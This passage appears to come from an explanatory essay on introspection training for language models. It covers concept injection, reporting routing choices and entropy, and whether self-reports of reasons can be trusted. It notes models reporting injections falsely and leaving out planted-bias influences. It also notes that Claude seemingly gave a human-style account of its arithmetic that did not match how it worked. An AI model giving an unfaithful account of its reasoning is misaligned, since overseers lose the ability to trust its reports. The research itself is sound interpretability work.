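Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, avoided yes-or-no questions because injections made Llama-3.1-8B favour "yes" just as strongly when the question was whether humans can breathe underwater. They instead asked their models which of ten sentences contained the injection. Training raised the average accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model from 9.6 to 60.6 per cent, where guessing gives 10 per cent.

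They also report that the training transferred to a task the model had not practised, choosing which of two sentences had received the stronger injection. Average accuracy rose from 30.2 to 52.2 per cent. Guessing gives 50 per cent, so most of the gain came from the model no longer choosing the wrong sentence more often than chance. The best of many combinations of layer and strengths reached 100 per cent, up from 49.9.

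### Reading, recomputing and predicting

To answer correctly about "cat" at layer 17, the model could *read* a trace of the router's choice in its activations, *recompute* the choice from the information the router received, or *predict* from the text which expert usually handles such a word. Accuracy alone does not distinguish these methods, but other tests could.

| Test | If the model reads | If it recomputes | If it predicts from the text |
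|---|---|---|---|
| A very different model learns from the same text and labels | It does worse | It does worse | It can do as well |
| A researcher changes what the router receives | The report follows | The report follows | The report stays the same |
| A researcher changes only the router's choice | The report follows | The report stays the same | The report stays the same |

Geiping's lookup table is a weak version of the first test because it contains the word but not the sentence around it. A second language model trained on the same labels would be a stronger test, as would the input-only probes that Singh and colleagues used to challenge claims of self-monitoring. Singh and colleagues also used shuffled labels, which offer a further check. The interventions are less clean in practice than in the table because, as in the experiments on competing beliefs, changing the activations may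 also alter a prediction made from the text.

The model can't directly read the entropy of its prediction at "cat". That prediction is complete only after the last layer, while attention at a given layer reaches only what earlier positions computed before that layer. A later position must therefore estimate the entropy from less finished activations. The estimate will usually be right, but it is most likely to fail when something unusual happens in the later steps that the estimate doesn't cover, which is when a developer would most want an accurate report.

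### From routing to reasons

Geiping recounts that Perez and Long proposed in 2023 that training models on checkable questions about themselves might make their other self-reports more reliable. His tests offer little support for this. After learning all twelve questions, LFM2.5 predicted its own behaviour correctly 39.9 per cent of the time, compared with 41.3 per cent before. Its honesty score rose only from 76.3 to 77.9 per cent. It reported 11.5 per cent of injected concepts, up from none, but also reported an injected concept in 8.0 per cent of the trials without an injection. The version trained on next-token questions detected 20.6 per cent of injected concepts and raised false alarms in 34.9 per cent of the trials without an injection.

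He also measured how often the models gave the answer that a planted bias favoured, and this rate hardly changed for the version trained on all twelve questions. However, that test does not measure whether a model reports following the bias.

A model's accuracy in reporting its routing or entropy is no basis for trusting its account of its reasons, because there are good grounds to expect little transfer from one to the other. The top expert for "cat" is a single number at a known place, while the reason for choosing option C may be spread over many layers and positions and is not recorded in any log. A model asked for a reason can also imitate human explanations, as Claude seems to have done when it described carrying the 1.

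Training on hints is more relevant because it teaches a model to report an influence that models without this training often leave out. Guo and colleagues found that this skill extended to new behaviour. After they taught a model to answer nonsense questions with hints, without giving it any explanations for them, it correctly described the effect of removing the hint in 90.5 per cent of cases.

But they trained and tested each model on a single kind of cue, and the question always identified the cue. A user who doesn't know what influenced an answer would have to ask about each part of the prompt. If the influence is a bias the model acquired in training, the prompt contains nothing to remove, so this method has no correct answer to train on.
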